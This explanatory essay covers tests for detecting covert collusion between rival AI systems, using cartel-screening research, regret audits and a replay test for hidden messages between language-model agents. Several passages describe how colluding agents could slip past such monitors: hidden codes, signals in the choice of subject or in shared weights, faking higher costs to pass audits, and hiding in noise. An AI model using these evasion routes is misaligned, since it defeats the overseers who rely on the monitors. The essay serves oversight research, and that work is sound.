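In the patrol example, A's honest patrols have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, the overseer subtracts each day's patrol from 54 and adds the result to a running total. The overseer resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative and raises the alarm when it passes 60. In the following invented log, a truce begins on day 4 and lowers the mean to 48.

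| Day | Patrol | 54 minus patrol | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | −9 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 58 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 52 | 2 | 11 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 | 29 |
| 7 | 57 | −3 | 26 |
| 8 | 44 | 10 | 36 |
| 9 | 49 | 5 | 41 |
| 10 | 39 | 15 | 56 |
| 11 | 47 | 7 | 63 |

The alarm goes off on day 11, the eighth day of the truce, because the small shortfalls add up. None of these patrols is remarkable on its own, since an honest A would choose 36 or less about once in 44 days.

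Engineers judge a CUSUM by its average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm. When nothing has changed, a CUSUM that tests for both rises and falls has an average run length of 465, according to SigmaXL, another software company. Testing only for falls doubles this to about 931 days between false alarms. After a fall of one standard deviation, standard tables give an average delay of 10.4 days before the alarm. Lowering h to 4 would cut the delay to 8.4 days but increase false alarms to about one every 335 days.

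Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the truce lowered A's average by only half a standard deviation, to 54, the average delay with h at 5 would be 38 days.

The published run lengths assume that the overseer knows the honest mean and standard deviation, which is unlikely in practice, according to SigmaXL. If A's true honest mean were 58 and the overseer believed it was 60, false alarms would come about every 250 days instead of every 931. The run lengths also assume that each day's residual is independent of the next. A week of fog that the regression doesn't account for could push the total past 60 even if there were no truce.

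### Why a cartel's end is easier to see than its start

A new cartel can raise its prices gradually to avoid attention. When it collapses, according to Harrington and Imhof, its members can no longer manage prices together, so prices often fall sharply. The Italian pasta cartel fits this pattern. It began in October 2006 but had no visible effect on prices until June 2007. Prices fell by about 20% after the cartel was detected in March 2008.

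Outsiders triggered the collapse of the Mexican drug cartel, whose insulin prices suddenly dropped and began to vary. In *Bid Rigging In Public Procurement Of Generic Drugs In Mexico*, Estrada and Vazquez (2013) studied tenders held in 52 locations between 2003 and 2008. Nobody at the health provider had compared results across those locations, although the same firms bid in all of them. For six suspicious drugs, the lowest bid was the same in 77% of tenders on average before the break in prices, regardless of which firm won. Three or four firms held nearly all of the insulin market, and their shares converged as they took turns winning.

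In November 2005, a new bidder offered imported insulin at 22% below the prevailing price, and the pattern broke down. In 2006 the cartel firms accused the new bidder of predatory pricing. They later told investigators that prices had fallen because their own costs had, but could not prove it. For saline solutions, the pattern broke down in July 2006, when the health provider began to combine its many local contracts into a few large national ones. Investigators also found that executives had communicated regularly, and more often before major tenders. In 2010 the authority ruled that the firms had rigged bids for both products and fined them a total of $12 million.

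According to an account in Competition Policy International, the case began when the health provider complained informally about "strange patterns" in its tenders, not with a statistical test. The charts then helped the authority focus its investigation and later persuade judges.

A sudden price fall does not prove that a cartel existed. Harrington and Imhof present the prices of insulin and calcium as evidence of a cartel's collapse, but Estrada and Vazquez considered calcium ambiguous. In April 2005 a newcomer offered calcium at 46% below the prevailing price, which could lower prices even without a cartel. The established sellers' market shares also had not converged as they had for insulin.

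If A and B agreed to a truce before the log began, the log would not show the truce starting, and an overseer would have to wait for it to end. A government could end it by replacing A with a version that doesn't know about the agreement, much as the newcomer disrupted the insulin cartel. If B's patrols then changed sharply, the overseers would have a reason to investigate, although B might only be responding to a more aggressive A.

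### Switching between two regimes

Some groups alternate between collusion and competition, which a test for a single break handles poorly. *Collusion in Repeated Procurement Auction* (Ishii, 2008) examined 139 road-paving tenders held by the Japanese city of Ibaraki between 2002 and 2006. The city announced a maximum and a minimum price a week before each tender. In 123 tenders, the winning bid was about 93% of the maximum. In the other 16, it equalled the minimum price, which was between 77% and 85% of the maximum. No winning bid fell between 85% and 90% of the maximum.

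In 13 of these 16 price wars, every firm bid the minimum, so the city chose the winner by lottery. Twelve of the wars involved one of two firms. One was in four wars in the spring and summer of 2002 and then left the market. The other was in eight over five months of 2004, but it also bid in 53 tenders without a war. Ishii suggests that the remaining firms had agreed to bid the minimum whenever they faced an outsider. The bidders could see who else was competing when they collected the technical documents, and their profits were so thin that winning at the minimum price probably lost them money.

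Nobody had filed a legal case against these firms, and Ishii concedes that price wars alone do not prove collusion. Four of the 16 wars remain unexplained. The stronger evidence is the combination of a gap in the prices, a trigger that bidders could see in advance and a sacrifice that made little sense for a firm acting alone.

An overseer could look for the same combination at sea. If A's patrols cluster around 20 on most days and around 60 when a third navy is present, a histogram will show two separate peaks. An honest A would also patrol more when another navy appeared, but probably in proportion to the number of ships. Practice contests with a third navy would show how large an increase to expect.

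### Honest causes of a break

AI systems change abruptly for many reasons that have nothing to do with collusion.

- **Model updates.** A new version of A may simply patrol less. If A and B share a base model, an update to it could change both systems on the same day.
- **New instructions.** A government may order restraint, or reword an order without intending any change. In the simulated markets, small differences in wording were enough to shift prices.
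- **Real events.** A storm, the loss of ships or the start of peace talks can lower both sides' patrols at once.
- **Changes to the record.** A new sensor or logging format can alter the numbers without altering the patrols.

With a complete log, the overseers can compare the date of a break with the dates of these changes. Crede used France and Germany as comparisons for Italy and Spain, and a third fleet on the same sea could be a comparison here. If that fleet also cut its patrols that week, the weather or the news is a likely explanation.

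If A's scores fell when it was updated, the update may have made it weaker, but the new version might also be the first one willing to collude. To check, the overseers should run the old and new versions through the same practice contests against an honest opponent. If the new version averages 48 there too, the update made it weaker, which explains the fall. If it averages 60 in practice and 48 against B, the fall has another explanation, possibly collusion.

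### What an auditor can do with a copied system

Overseers can return an AI system to an earlier point, change one input and see what it does differently, provided that they have kept the exact model, its instructions, its memory and every input it received. They can also repeat the same run many times to see how much of the system's behaviour is random. Investigators cannot do this with the managers of a human cartel. Tran and Yu used this advantage when they copied a simulated market and forced a price cut in the copy.

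The copy has to behave like the original. When Denamganaï replayed sellers' unchanged prompts, the most common reply matched the action in the log 84% of the time in one set of markets and 92% in another. This check is impossible if the developer deletes old versions of its model, so the overseers should require it to keep every version it has deployed.

### Retraining one system against its rival

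If two systems are colluding, one of them can probably do better by exploiting the other's restraint. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) bases a test on this idea.

Courthoud used a market like Calvano and colleagues', but with only five possible prices. Two Q-learning programs learned side by side until their choices settled, usually at high prices. Courthoud then froze one program's strategy and made the other explore again from the beginning. The retrained program found a strategy that earned more than collusion had.

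The original programs had missed this strategy because they rarely tried an unusual price towards the end of training, and almost never tried two in a row. They therefore learned that a single price cut leads to punishment, but did not discover longer sequences that would be profitable. A program that starts exploring again against a fixed rival can find them.

As a control, Courthoud fixed the rival at the competitive price, and retraining brought no improvement. This control is easy to pass, because by definition no strategy can beat the competitive price when the rival always charges it. Real rivals that don't collude still make mistakes, and a retrained program might learn to exploit those too. An improvement after retraining would then show that the rival had a weakness, which could come from either collusion or poor learning.

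The test also worked on programs that could see only their own last price. These programs also kept prices high, although neither could react to the other. When Courthoud forced one to cut its price, the rival did nothing, so an auditor looking only for reactions to a rival's moves would have found none. But the program that had been forced to cut lowered its price further for a few periods before returning to the old level.

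Retraining is slow, since the programs originally needed between 500,000 and 1.5 million periods to settle. The rival also has to stay frozen throughout. Courthoud calls the full test infeasible in practice and offers a less demanding version that needs only one firm's data. For each combination of situation and price, this version takes the most recent profit and the situation that followed. It then calculates the best strategy based on these records and tries it against the rival.

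The less demanding version led colluding programs to choose more competitive prices, but the results were noisier. In the standard market, the new strategy did not earn significantly more, perhaps because it fitted noise in the data. Courthoud's online summary of *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* calls this version "extremely successful" in a controlled setting, which seems overstated given these profits.

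The less demanding version would be even harder to apply to a patrol log. Suppose A has five patrol levels and its situation consists of both sides' patrols from the day before. That gives 25 situations and 125 combinations of situation and move. During a stable truce, A and B would repeat a handful of these for 200 days, so the log would contain almost nothing about how B responds when A increases its patrols. The Q-learning programs produced this kind of information by trying prices at random, but a government would not want its navy to choose patrol levels that way.

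### Rewording a message and replaying the reaction

Denamganaï's replay test of reworded messages, from October 2026, needs far less data. It produces a score called Partner-Outsider Positive Listening, or PoPLi.

The partner is the agent that may be receiving a hidden instruction. The outsider is a fresh copy of its model with the same role and public history, but without its private instructions, memory or notes. For either listener, sensitivity to wording is

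PL = average of TV(replies to the original message, replies to the reworded message)

TV is the total variation distance, used earlier to measure how much B's choices shift after a move by A. The average covers the sampled turns. The score is then

PoPLi = PL(partner) − PL(outsider)

Suppose the partner answers the original message five times and holds its price every time. After the rewording, it holds its price once and lowers it four times, so the distance is 0.8. If two sets of replies to the unchanged message differ by 0.2 by chance, the partner's corrected sensitivity is 0.6. If the outsider's corrected sensitivity is 0, the score is 0.6.

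Denamganaï tried the test in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all language models. Each of the five conditions had ten markets. In four of the conditions, two sellers shared a reward that gave them a reason to collude. The last condition has two rows in the table because the speaker's plain words sometimes agreed with the hidden instruction and sometimes contradicted it.

| Market condition | PoPLi | 95% interval |
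|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Shared reward, intention stated openly | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Shared reward and a code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Code, with a stated intention that agrees | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Code, with a stated intention that contradicts it | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

The scores separate the markets with a code from those without one, and the two groups' intervals don't overlap. A monitor that read every seller's messages did much worse. It flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion, because ordinary sellers talked openly about price floors.

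The outsider hardly ever changed its behaviour, raising its price in 89% of its replies to unchanged messages. To check whether this habit explained the result, Denamganaï also measured each listener's replies against its own usual price. The scores were then between 0.39 and 0.64 with a code and between −0.05 and 0.05 without one, so the habit does not seem to be the explanation. There is weaker evidence that the messages influenced the outsider at all. When the speaker stated an intention openly, the outsider's choices shifted by only 0.05 on the main measure, with an interval that barely excluded zero.

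The test takes little computation. Each row of 40 sampled turns needed 1,840 replies from the two listeners, while retraining can take hundreds of thousands of periods.

### What the replay test cannot see

A positive score shows that an agent is using a private channel, but not that it is colluding. The test can also miss collusion that doesn't use a private channel. In the second row of the table, the two sellers had a shared reward but no code, and their score was indistinguishable from that of honest sellers. The test would miss a tacit truce between A and B for the same reason.

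Denamganaï lists several other blind spots:

- a code that depends on which subject the speaker chooses, since rewording leaves the subject unchanged
- an agreement carried by earlier messages, because the test rewords only the latest one
- a convention built into the model's weights, which the outsider would share
- colluders who expect the test and find a way to authenticate their messages.

The shared convention matters most if A and B run on the same base model. The outsider might then react to the hidden signal as the partner does, which would shrink the score towards zero. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider from another developer, but has not yet tested this.

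The experiment was also an easy case. It used one model and one kind of market, and a script wrote the speaker's messages. The researcher chose a code that rewording the messages would destroy. The results show that the test can detect an agent that follows such a code, but not that it would detect a code that two systems had devised themselves.

The method might extend to signals hidden in moves, which would be useful because rival navies may exchange no messages. If the overseers suspected that B was hiding signals in its patrols, they could change a detail that should not matter, such as the exact minute of departure, and replay the day. If A reacted to the change but a fresh copy of A did not, that would suggest the detail carried meaning. Denamganaï tested the method only on messages, so this use remains a proposal.

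### Whether hostile sides could run these tests

Each government controls only its own system, which rules out some of the tests but not all of them.

| Test | What A's government would need | Could it run the test alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural break or CUSUM | A's log, public conditions, dates of updates and orders | Yes |
| Retraining A against a frozen B | A working copy of B | No |
| Retraining A on its own log | A log with many different moves | In principle |
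| Replay with A as the listener | A's logged inputs and a stored copy of A | Yes |
| Replay with B as the listener | B's logged inputs and a copy of B | No |

The replay test suits hostile governments because neither needs the other's help to run it. A's government already has A's memory, A's private instructions and every message A received from B. It can reword B's messages and see whether A reacts more strongly than a fresh copy would. If A and B send each other instructions, this should expose A's half of the exchange. If A only sends and B only listens, A's government would find nothing, and only B's government could detect the reaction.

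A's government could also provoke the real B, for example by ordering heavy patrols on randomly chosen days and recording how B responds. Random dates would help separate B's response from the effects of the weather and the news. But B's government could mistake a surge for preparation for an attack, and an honest B might respond just as strongly as one punishing a broken truce. A warning would reduce the danger, but it could change B's response.

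Tests that need both systems would require the two governments to cooperate. Each could place a copy of its system in a neutral laboratory that released only the scores. Both would worry about theft, since an enemy with a stolen copy could rehearse against the system that commands the fleet. The laboratory would also have to confirm that each copy was the version in use at sea, because a government with something to hide could submit a version that doesn't collude.

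## Tests of whether each system's moves serve its own side

Courthoud retrained a program to test whether it could have done better against its rival. An auditor can sometimes answer the same question from an ordinary log, without a copy of either system. Real competitors take the gains they can see, so a player that repeatedly passes up easy gains is either competing badly or not competing.

### Winning bids with room to spare

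Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found a strange gap in the bids for Japanese public works. They subtracted the lowest rival bid from each firm's bid and divided the result by the reserve price, the most the buyer would pay. This margin is negative for a winning bid and positive for a losing one. In about 7,100 city auctions, half of the losing bids were above the winning bid by no more than 2% of the reserve price, yet very few were almost equal to it. Bids in about 78,000 national auctions had the same gap.

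Many winners could therefore have bid slightly more and still won. An honest firm that noticed this would raise its bids until close losing bids made further increases risky. A cartel has a reason to leave a gap between the winning bid and the losing bids, as with the Swiss cover bids.

Rounding does not explain the gap, since there was no similar gap between the second-lowest bid and the other losing bids. Later renegotiation does not explain it either, because the contracts tied payments for extra work to the original bid. Chassang and colleagues also looked at four groups of firms that Japan's competition authority accused of rigging bids. In three of them, the gap disappeared after the investigation began. The firms in the fourth group, which made pre-stressed concrete, at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding.

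### Why honest costs cannot explain it

Suppose a firm would pay c to do a job and believes that a bid of b will win with probability D(b). Its expected profit is (b − c) × D(b). If the firm is competing, no higher bid b′ can have a larger expected profit:

(b − c) × D(b) ≥ (b′ − c) × D(b′)

Rearranging this gives

b × D(b) − b′ × D(b′) ≥ c × [D(b) − D(b′)]

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because costs are never negative and a higher bid never wins more often. Therefore b′ × D(b′) cannot exceed b × D(b), so bidding 1% more must reduce the chance of winning by at least about 1%. If a firm won 25% of its auctions, it should have won at most about 24.75% with bids 1% higher. If it would still have won 25%, it could have earned more by bidding higher, whatever its costs were.

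Nobody can observe what a firm believed about its chances of winning. But if firms learn the results of past auctions, their average belief over many auctions should be close to how often such bids won. As in the dependence tests, the auditor must not select cases using anything that happened after the bids, since looking only at a firm's wins would make each of its bids seem certain to win.

These assumptions are much weaker than those of Bajari and Ye, whose tests require each firm to know its own costs but not its rivals'. Here, costs can differ between firms, change from one auction to the next, and rise and fall together. Firms can have any private information and may not know their own costs. The main restriction is that winning a contract must not change a firm's later costs, which rules out firms that become too busy or learn from the work.

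Chassang and colleagues also checked whether firms could have earned more by bidding less. In the city of Tsuchiura, where other evidence suggests collusion before October 2009, raising every bid by 0.08% would have barely changed how often firms won. Cutting every bid by 2% would have raised their share of wins from 22.6% to 66.2%. At these average win rates, the cut would have raised expected profit for any firm whose cost was below about 97% of its original bid.

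Testing bid cuts and bid increases together is more powerful than testing either alone. High costs could explain why a firm did not cut its bids, but they also make raising bids more profitable, because a firm with higher costs loses less when it wins less often. Using only small increases, Chassang and colleagues concluded with 95% confidence that at most 87% of the Tsuchiura bids were consistent with competition. When they added the 2% cut and assumed that firms bid at least 2.5% above cost, the maximum fell to 40%.

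The test is weaker when honest and rigged auctions are mixed. Testing only small increases exposed very few suspicious bids across all the city auctions or across all the national ones. Failing the test also does not prove collusion, because a firm that bids foolishly can fail too.

### Near-winners and near-losers

Many cartels take turns winning or let the current supplier keep each contract. Honest firms can produce the same patterns, because a firm that is already busy may face higher costs, and a current supplier knows the job. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) separates the two explanations by looking at near-ties between bids.

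An honest firm cannot predict its rivals' bids exactly. When its bid is almost level with the best rival bid, it should win about half the time, whether or not it is busy. Firms that barely won should therefore resemble firms that barely lost. The test measures

β = average x of firms that barely lost − average x of firms that barely won

Here x could be the value of the work a firm has recently won, or it could be 1 for the current supplier and 0 for everyone else. This method, called a regression-discontinuity test, fits a line to the data on each side of the tie and tests for a jump between the two lines. If the firms are competing, β should be close to zero.

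Kawai and colleagues first tried the test on school milk contracts in Ohio. Three dairies around Cincinnati had agreed not to undercut whichever of them had supplied a district the year before. When current suppliers took part in the cartel's auctions, they won 86% of the time, excluding two years when the cartel broke down. The rate was 81% in auctions without any cartel member. These rates are too similar to reveal much.

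The near-ties were more informative. In the cartel's auctions, firms that barely won were 38 percentage points more likely to be the current supplier than firms that barely lost. In the other auctions, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. The cartel estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 73 points, because it comes from only 266 bids.

The researchers then examined about 11,200 municipal auctions in Japan that had not led to any charges. Among relatively high bids, firms that barely lost had won 0.24 standard deviations more work in the previous 90 days than firms that barely won, as one would expect if firms were taking turns. Among low bids, workload did not differ significantly, although current suppliers still had an advantage. Second- and third-placed firms did not differ significantly, which makes sense because a cartel has little reason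 to arrange the order of its losers.

This test, unlike the missing-bids test, still works if winning a contract changes a firm's later costs. It is also safe, meaning the share of honest firms it flags approaches zero as the data grow. This holds only if preparing a bid costs something and a tiny change in one firm's bid does not drastically change another's future profits.

Kawai and colleagues suggest extending the test to auctions in which every bidder pays, win or lose. Patrols are similar, since both navies burn fuel. Suppose whichever fleet sends more ships to a strait controls it for the day. On days when the fleets differ by one ship, the winner should not depend on who won the day before. If the previous day's loser nearly always wins these close contests, A and B are probably taking turns. The test works only if the fleets commit at the same time. If B can see A's fleet first,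 it can send exactly one more ship whenever it wants the strait.

### Regret in a two-by-two game

Auction rules make it easy to calculate whether a different bid would have won. Regret applies the same idea to any contest in which the auditor can score the outcomes:

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u(σ(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, aₜ and bₜ are the moves of A and B in round t, and u is A's payoff. The rule σ replaces each of A's moves with another, such as going south whenever A went north. R is A's average gain from the best rule if B's moves stay the same. Researchers call this version calibrated regret.

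In the earlier example, A and B each patrolled the north on half of all days but chose different sectors on 80% of days. Suppose A's government wants its fleet to meet B's, so A scores 1 when they choose the same sector and 0 otherwise. A 200-day log would contain these numbers of days:

| | B in the north | B in the south |
|---|---|---|
| A in the north | 20 | 80 |
| A in the south | 80 | 20 |

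A met B on 40 days and averaged a score of 0.2. If A had always gone north, it would have met B on 100 days and averaged 0.5. If it had gone the opposite way every day, it would have met B on 160 days and averaged 0.8. That is the best possible rule, so A's regret is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An honest A that chose at random would have an apparent regret of about 0.04 by luck.

A's moves looked random on their own, but the regret calculation also uses B's moves, so it can detect the pattern. It cannot show why the pattern exists. If B's government wants to avoid A, B has no regret and may simply have learned to predict where A will go. If both governments want their fleets to meet, both systems have a regret of 0.6, which is harder to explain without collusion.

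Best-in-hindsight regret is a weaker measure that compares A's moves only with making the same move every time. It is 0.3 in this example, but it can miss collusion. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, describe a seller that can recognise buyers who will not pay more than 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. No single price would earn it more, so its best-in-hindsight regret is not positive. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

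### An audit that needs only one side's log

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose that regulators require every seller to show that its pricing algorithm has low calibrated regret. They argue that a seller is not colluding if it responds to the market almost as well as it can, whatever its rivals do. The seller logs how likely its algorithm was to choose each price, which price it chose and how much it sold. The audit does not need the rivals' logs, so it would be convenient for governments that are hostile to each other.

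The log does not show what the seller would have sold at other prices. The audit estimates this from the rounds in which the algorithm chose those prices, giving more weight to rarer choices. Suppose an algorithm charges 5 with a probability of 10% and sells 30 units whenever it does. The audit counts 300 units for each of those rounds and zero for the others, so the average is 30.

The regulator may not know the seller's costs, so the audit tries every cost in a plausible range and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. Passing therefore means that, for at least one plausible cost, the seller could not have earned much more by systematically changing its prices, but it does not guarantee that those prices were low.

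The regulator sets a target regret, r, and an error rate, such as 5%. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes at least 95% of the time. One whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails at least 95% of the time. A seller between these levels could pass or fail. The number of rounds that guarantees these results is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kp/r)² × (1/q + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, p is the highest price, α is the error rate and q is the smallest probability that the algorithm gives to any price. As a rough guide for patrols, suppose there are five patrol levels, the highest payoff is 1, r is 0.1 and both α and q are 5%. The formula gives about 15 million rounds, or more than 40,000 years of daily patrols.

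Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the designers recommend the method for online markets with huge numbers of transactions. Overseers who know B's moves and can score every combination of moves don't have to estimate what the alternatives would have achieved. They therefore need far less data, and 200 days were more than enough in the north–south example.

The first audit also required the algorithm to try every price occasionally. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, removed this requirement by pessimistically assuming that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as at the nearest lower price it used. A seller that charges 5 every day therefore seems to be giving up profit by not charging 6, and it may fail the audit until it tries 6 and sells less.

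This puts the burden of proof on the seller, which is reasonable when trying a new price costs little. It would be less reasonable to fail a patrol system for never trying a very heavy patrol, which could start a crisis.

The audit tests one run of an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. A seller that tosses a coin to decide whether to collude should pass in any run where the toss leads it to compete.

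### Passing by appearing to have higher costs

A seller can pass these audits by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. The audits' designers demonstrated this with two Q-learning programs that competed as sellers for a million rounds. Their true costs were 0.1 and 0.2, and they usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, although the highest competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55.

The first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1. If its cost had been 0.3, the same prices would have produced about 0.003. An audit with a threshold of 0.006 would flag the seller if the regulator knew its true cost, but pass it if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. The program had the correct cost and still settled on prices that suited a higher one, so the seller did not have to lie.

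Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating the market to narrow the range of plausible costs. They also acknowledge that a seller can fail the test without colluding if its algorithm is bad at maximising profit, but they consider this a minor problem because good algorithms are easy to find. A government would have reason to retrain its system whether the cause was incompetence or collusion, but only collusion would give it reason to suspect the other side's system.

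### Hiding in honest noise

The collusion that Xu and colleagues studied can pass a regret audit because the auditor has to set the threshold high enough for honest bidders to pass. Even an honest bidder has some regret, since random variation in its choices makes some of its bids too high or too low.

In one model, each bidder bids half of what an item is worth to it, plus noise. With item values between 0 and 1 and a noise level of 0.10, honest bidders had a regret of 0.0084. Doubling the noise raised this to 0.0342. Colluders had just as much noise but shared it, so their bids tended to rise and fall together. This made their regret lower than that of honest bidders, because bidding higher than usual is partly the right response when a rival's bid is likely to be unusually high. When two colluders shared almost all of their noise at the 0.10 level, their regret was 0.0068 lower than that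 of honest bidders.

Any threshold that passed the honest bidders would therefore pass the colluders too. Xu and colleagues proved that colluders of this kind always have some regret. They didn't prove that this regret never exceeds the honest level, but it never did in the set-ups they simulated. The argument also depends on the variation in honest bidding being noise. If it reflects useful private information, honest bidders have less regret and the auditor can lower the threshold.

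Reducing the randomness of AI systems by lowering their temperature could make a regret audit more sensitive, but it could also make two systems on the same base model move more alike. In the experiment with 60 language-model agents, the average link between agents on the same base model weakened as the temperature rose. In the most detailed regression, the link fell from 0.070 at a temperature of zero to about zero at 1.0.

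### How much one player's moves help another

*Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) describes a method that looks for the advantage colluders gain, without assuming how they collude. The method records this advantage in a "collusion table", and the paper shows that it was effective in poker.

Suppose an auditor can estimate each player's expected winnings at any point in a three-player card game. The auditor compares these estimates before and after each choice, then averages the changes caused by each player. The results might look like this:

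| Whose choices | Effect on player 1 | Effect on player 2 | Effect on player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −1 | +4 | −3 |
| Player 2 | +4 | −1 | −3 |
| Player 3 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

In these invented figures, players 1 and 2 each give up a little to help the other, and player 3 loses as a result. The auditor needs a good way to estimate the value of each position and has to allow for luck and honest mistakes, but doesn't need to know whether the players helped each other by folding, raising or staying silent.

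In a contest between states, a move that helps the rival may also help the state that made it, unlike in poker, where one player's gain is another's loss apart from any fee to the house. A table for A and B should therefore measure how each system's moves affect both governments, especially its own.

### When restraint is right for both governments

Suppose A and B can each patrol at 20 or 60. A's government scores each day as follows, and B's government has the same preferences with the roles reversed.

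| | B patrols at 20 | B patrols at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A patrols at 20 | 6 | 2 |
| A patrols at 60 | 9 | 4 |

If both systems patrol at 20 every day, A scores 6 a day. It could score 9 by switching to 60 while B stayed at 20, so its regret is 3 a day and an audit would flag it. But if B responded with heavy patrols from the next day on, A would gain 3 on the first day and then score 4 instead of 6 on every later day. Both governments may prefer that the systems keep patrolling at 20.

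Hartline and colleagues would call this collusion, since each side holds back today only because of how its rival would respond later. They also object to pricing algorithms that take such responses into account. Their objection makes sense in a market, where customers pay more when sellers hold back, but in this example both principals benefit from the restraint. Daily regret is therefore the wrong measure for a government that wants its system to consider how the rival will react.

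Restraint can also be right without any threat. Suppose there is no risk of a clash when both sides patrol at 20, a 1% risk when one patrols at 60 and a 3% risk when both do. If A's government considers a clash as bad as losing 500 points, its expected scores become:

| | B patrols at 20 | B patrols at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A patrols at 20 | 6 | −3 |
| A patrols at 60 | 4 | −11 |

Now each system does best by patrolling at 20, whatever the other does. A's regret on the same log falls from 3 to 0. If B patrols at 20, A's restraint helps B's government whether or not clashes count, but counting them changes the effect on A's own government from a loss of 3 to a gain of 2. An auditor who measured only the help to B would therefore flag a system that was serving its own side.

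The result depends on how bad a government thinks a clash would be. In this example, if B patrols at 20, A should also patrol at 20 if the loss from a clash would be more than 300 points. If the defence ministry puts that loss at 200 points and the foreign ministry puts it at 500, they will disagree about whether A has any regret, even with a perfect log.

A neutral auditor who doesn't know the government's view could try a range of costs, as the pricing audits do. But A would pass the test under any range that included costs above 300. A colluding system could then be mistaken for a cautious one, just as the seller passed by appearing to have higher costs.

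A's government can avoid part of this problem if it records, before the patrols begin, how it values pressure, fuel and the risk of a clash. It can keep these values secret from B's government and still use them to audit A. Fixing them in advance also prevents officials from later choosing values that would clear or condemn the system.

Comparing A's moves against B with its moves against simulated opponents would also help. With a clash cost of 500, a cautious A should patrol lightly against any opponent as strong as B, so caution could not explain why A patrolled lightly only against B.

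## How often honest systems would be flagged

When collusion is rare, even an accurate test can flag more honest systems than colluding ones. Suppose overseers monitor 10,000 pairs of rival AI systems, 1% of which collude, using a test with a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The test flags 80 of the 100 colluding pairs but also 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 14% of the flagged pairs are colluding. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% without losing power would reduce the number of honest pairs flagged to about 10 and raise the share of flagged pairs that collude to about 89%.

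The general formula is

share of flagged pairs that collude = πP / [πP + (1 − π)α]

where π is the share of all pairs that collude, P is the power and α is the false-positive rate. With a power of 80%, it gives these results:

| Share of pairs that collude | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 7% | 44% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% | 99% |

Nobody knows π for AI systems that serve hostile sides, and the error rates are hard to measure too. Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues (2023), in *The value of screening tools in cartel cases*, point out that competition authorities seldom know how often a cartel screen is wrong, whereas doctors usually know this about a blood test. Cartels differ from one another far more than human bodies do, and too few are known to calculate reliable rates.

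A broad screen can produce many innocent leads, as American experience shows. According to the OECD's *Roundtable on Ex Officio Cartel Investigations* (2013), the US Federal Trade Commission began looking in 1998 for industries where prices were rising although output was flat and the industry was still in recession. It found about 600 and examined 25 more closely. It found innocent reasons for the price rises in all but three. The commission later monitored petrol prices in some 360 cities, and by 2013 it had traced every anomaly to something other than collusion, such as a broken pipeline or a refinery fault.

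A false-positive rate of 0.1% is also difficult to verify. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* measured detection at that rate using 3,894 honest discussions, and notes that this allows only four false alarms. A count that small can easily be off by a factor of two. If the true rate were 0.2%, the share of flagged pairs that are guilty in the first example would fall from 89% to 80%. Even if overseers saw no false alarms, they would need about 3,000 honest records to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. With 200-day logs, that is 600,000 days of patrols, so most of the records would have to come from simulations.

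Arve and colleagues recommend using several screens together. If two tests make independent errors, and overseers act only when a pair of systems fails both, a false-positive rate of 5% falls to 0.25%. Power falls from 80% to 64%, but the share of flagged pairs that are guilty rises from 14% to 72%. Real screens often make the same errors because they use the same data. Arve and colleagues simulated correlated screens and found that adding a second one still reduced false positives. The benefit could be small, however. If half the storms that cause a false positive on the first test also cause one on the second, the combined false-positive rate is 2.5%, and only about 21% of flagged pairs are guilty.

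### Many pairs, many statistics and repeated looks

False alarms multiply further when overseers test each pair in several ways or repeatedly. Overseers who calculate five statistics for each of 45 pairs every month will run 2,700 tests in a year. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they can expect 135 false alarms even if every system is honest. A Bonferroni correction for all 2,700 tests would require a p-value below 0.00002, which only very strong collusion would produce.

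A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of flags that are false. The overseers rank the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest one that is no greater than its rank times q/m, where q is the share of false flags they will tolerate. They then flag that pair and every pair with a smaller p-value. Suppose they test 45 pairs, set q at 10% and find that the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006 and 0.02. Their limits are 0.0022, 0.0044, 0.0067 and 0.0089, so if no later p-value is within its limit, the overseers flag three pairs. Bonferroni would flag only the first. The limit on false flags can fail under some kinds of dependence between tests, and tests of pairs that share a system may be dependent in these ways.

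Testing the same log repeatedly as it grows also makes overseers more likely to flag honest systems. If they check it ten times at equal intervals and use the ordinary 5% threshold each time, an honest pair has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) proposes a rule for AI agents that allows repeated checks. The monitor keeps a running measure of the evidence and raises an alarm only when that measure reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-positive rate of 5%.

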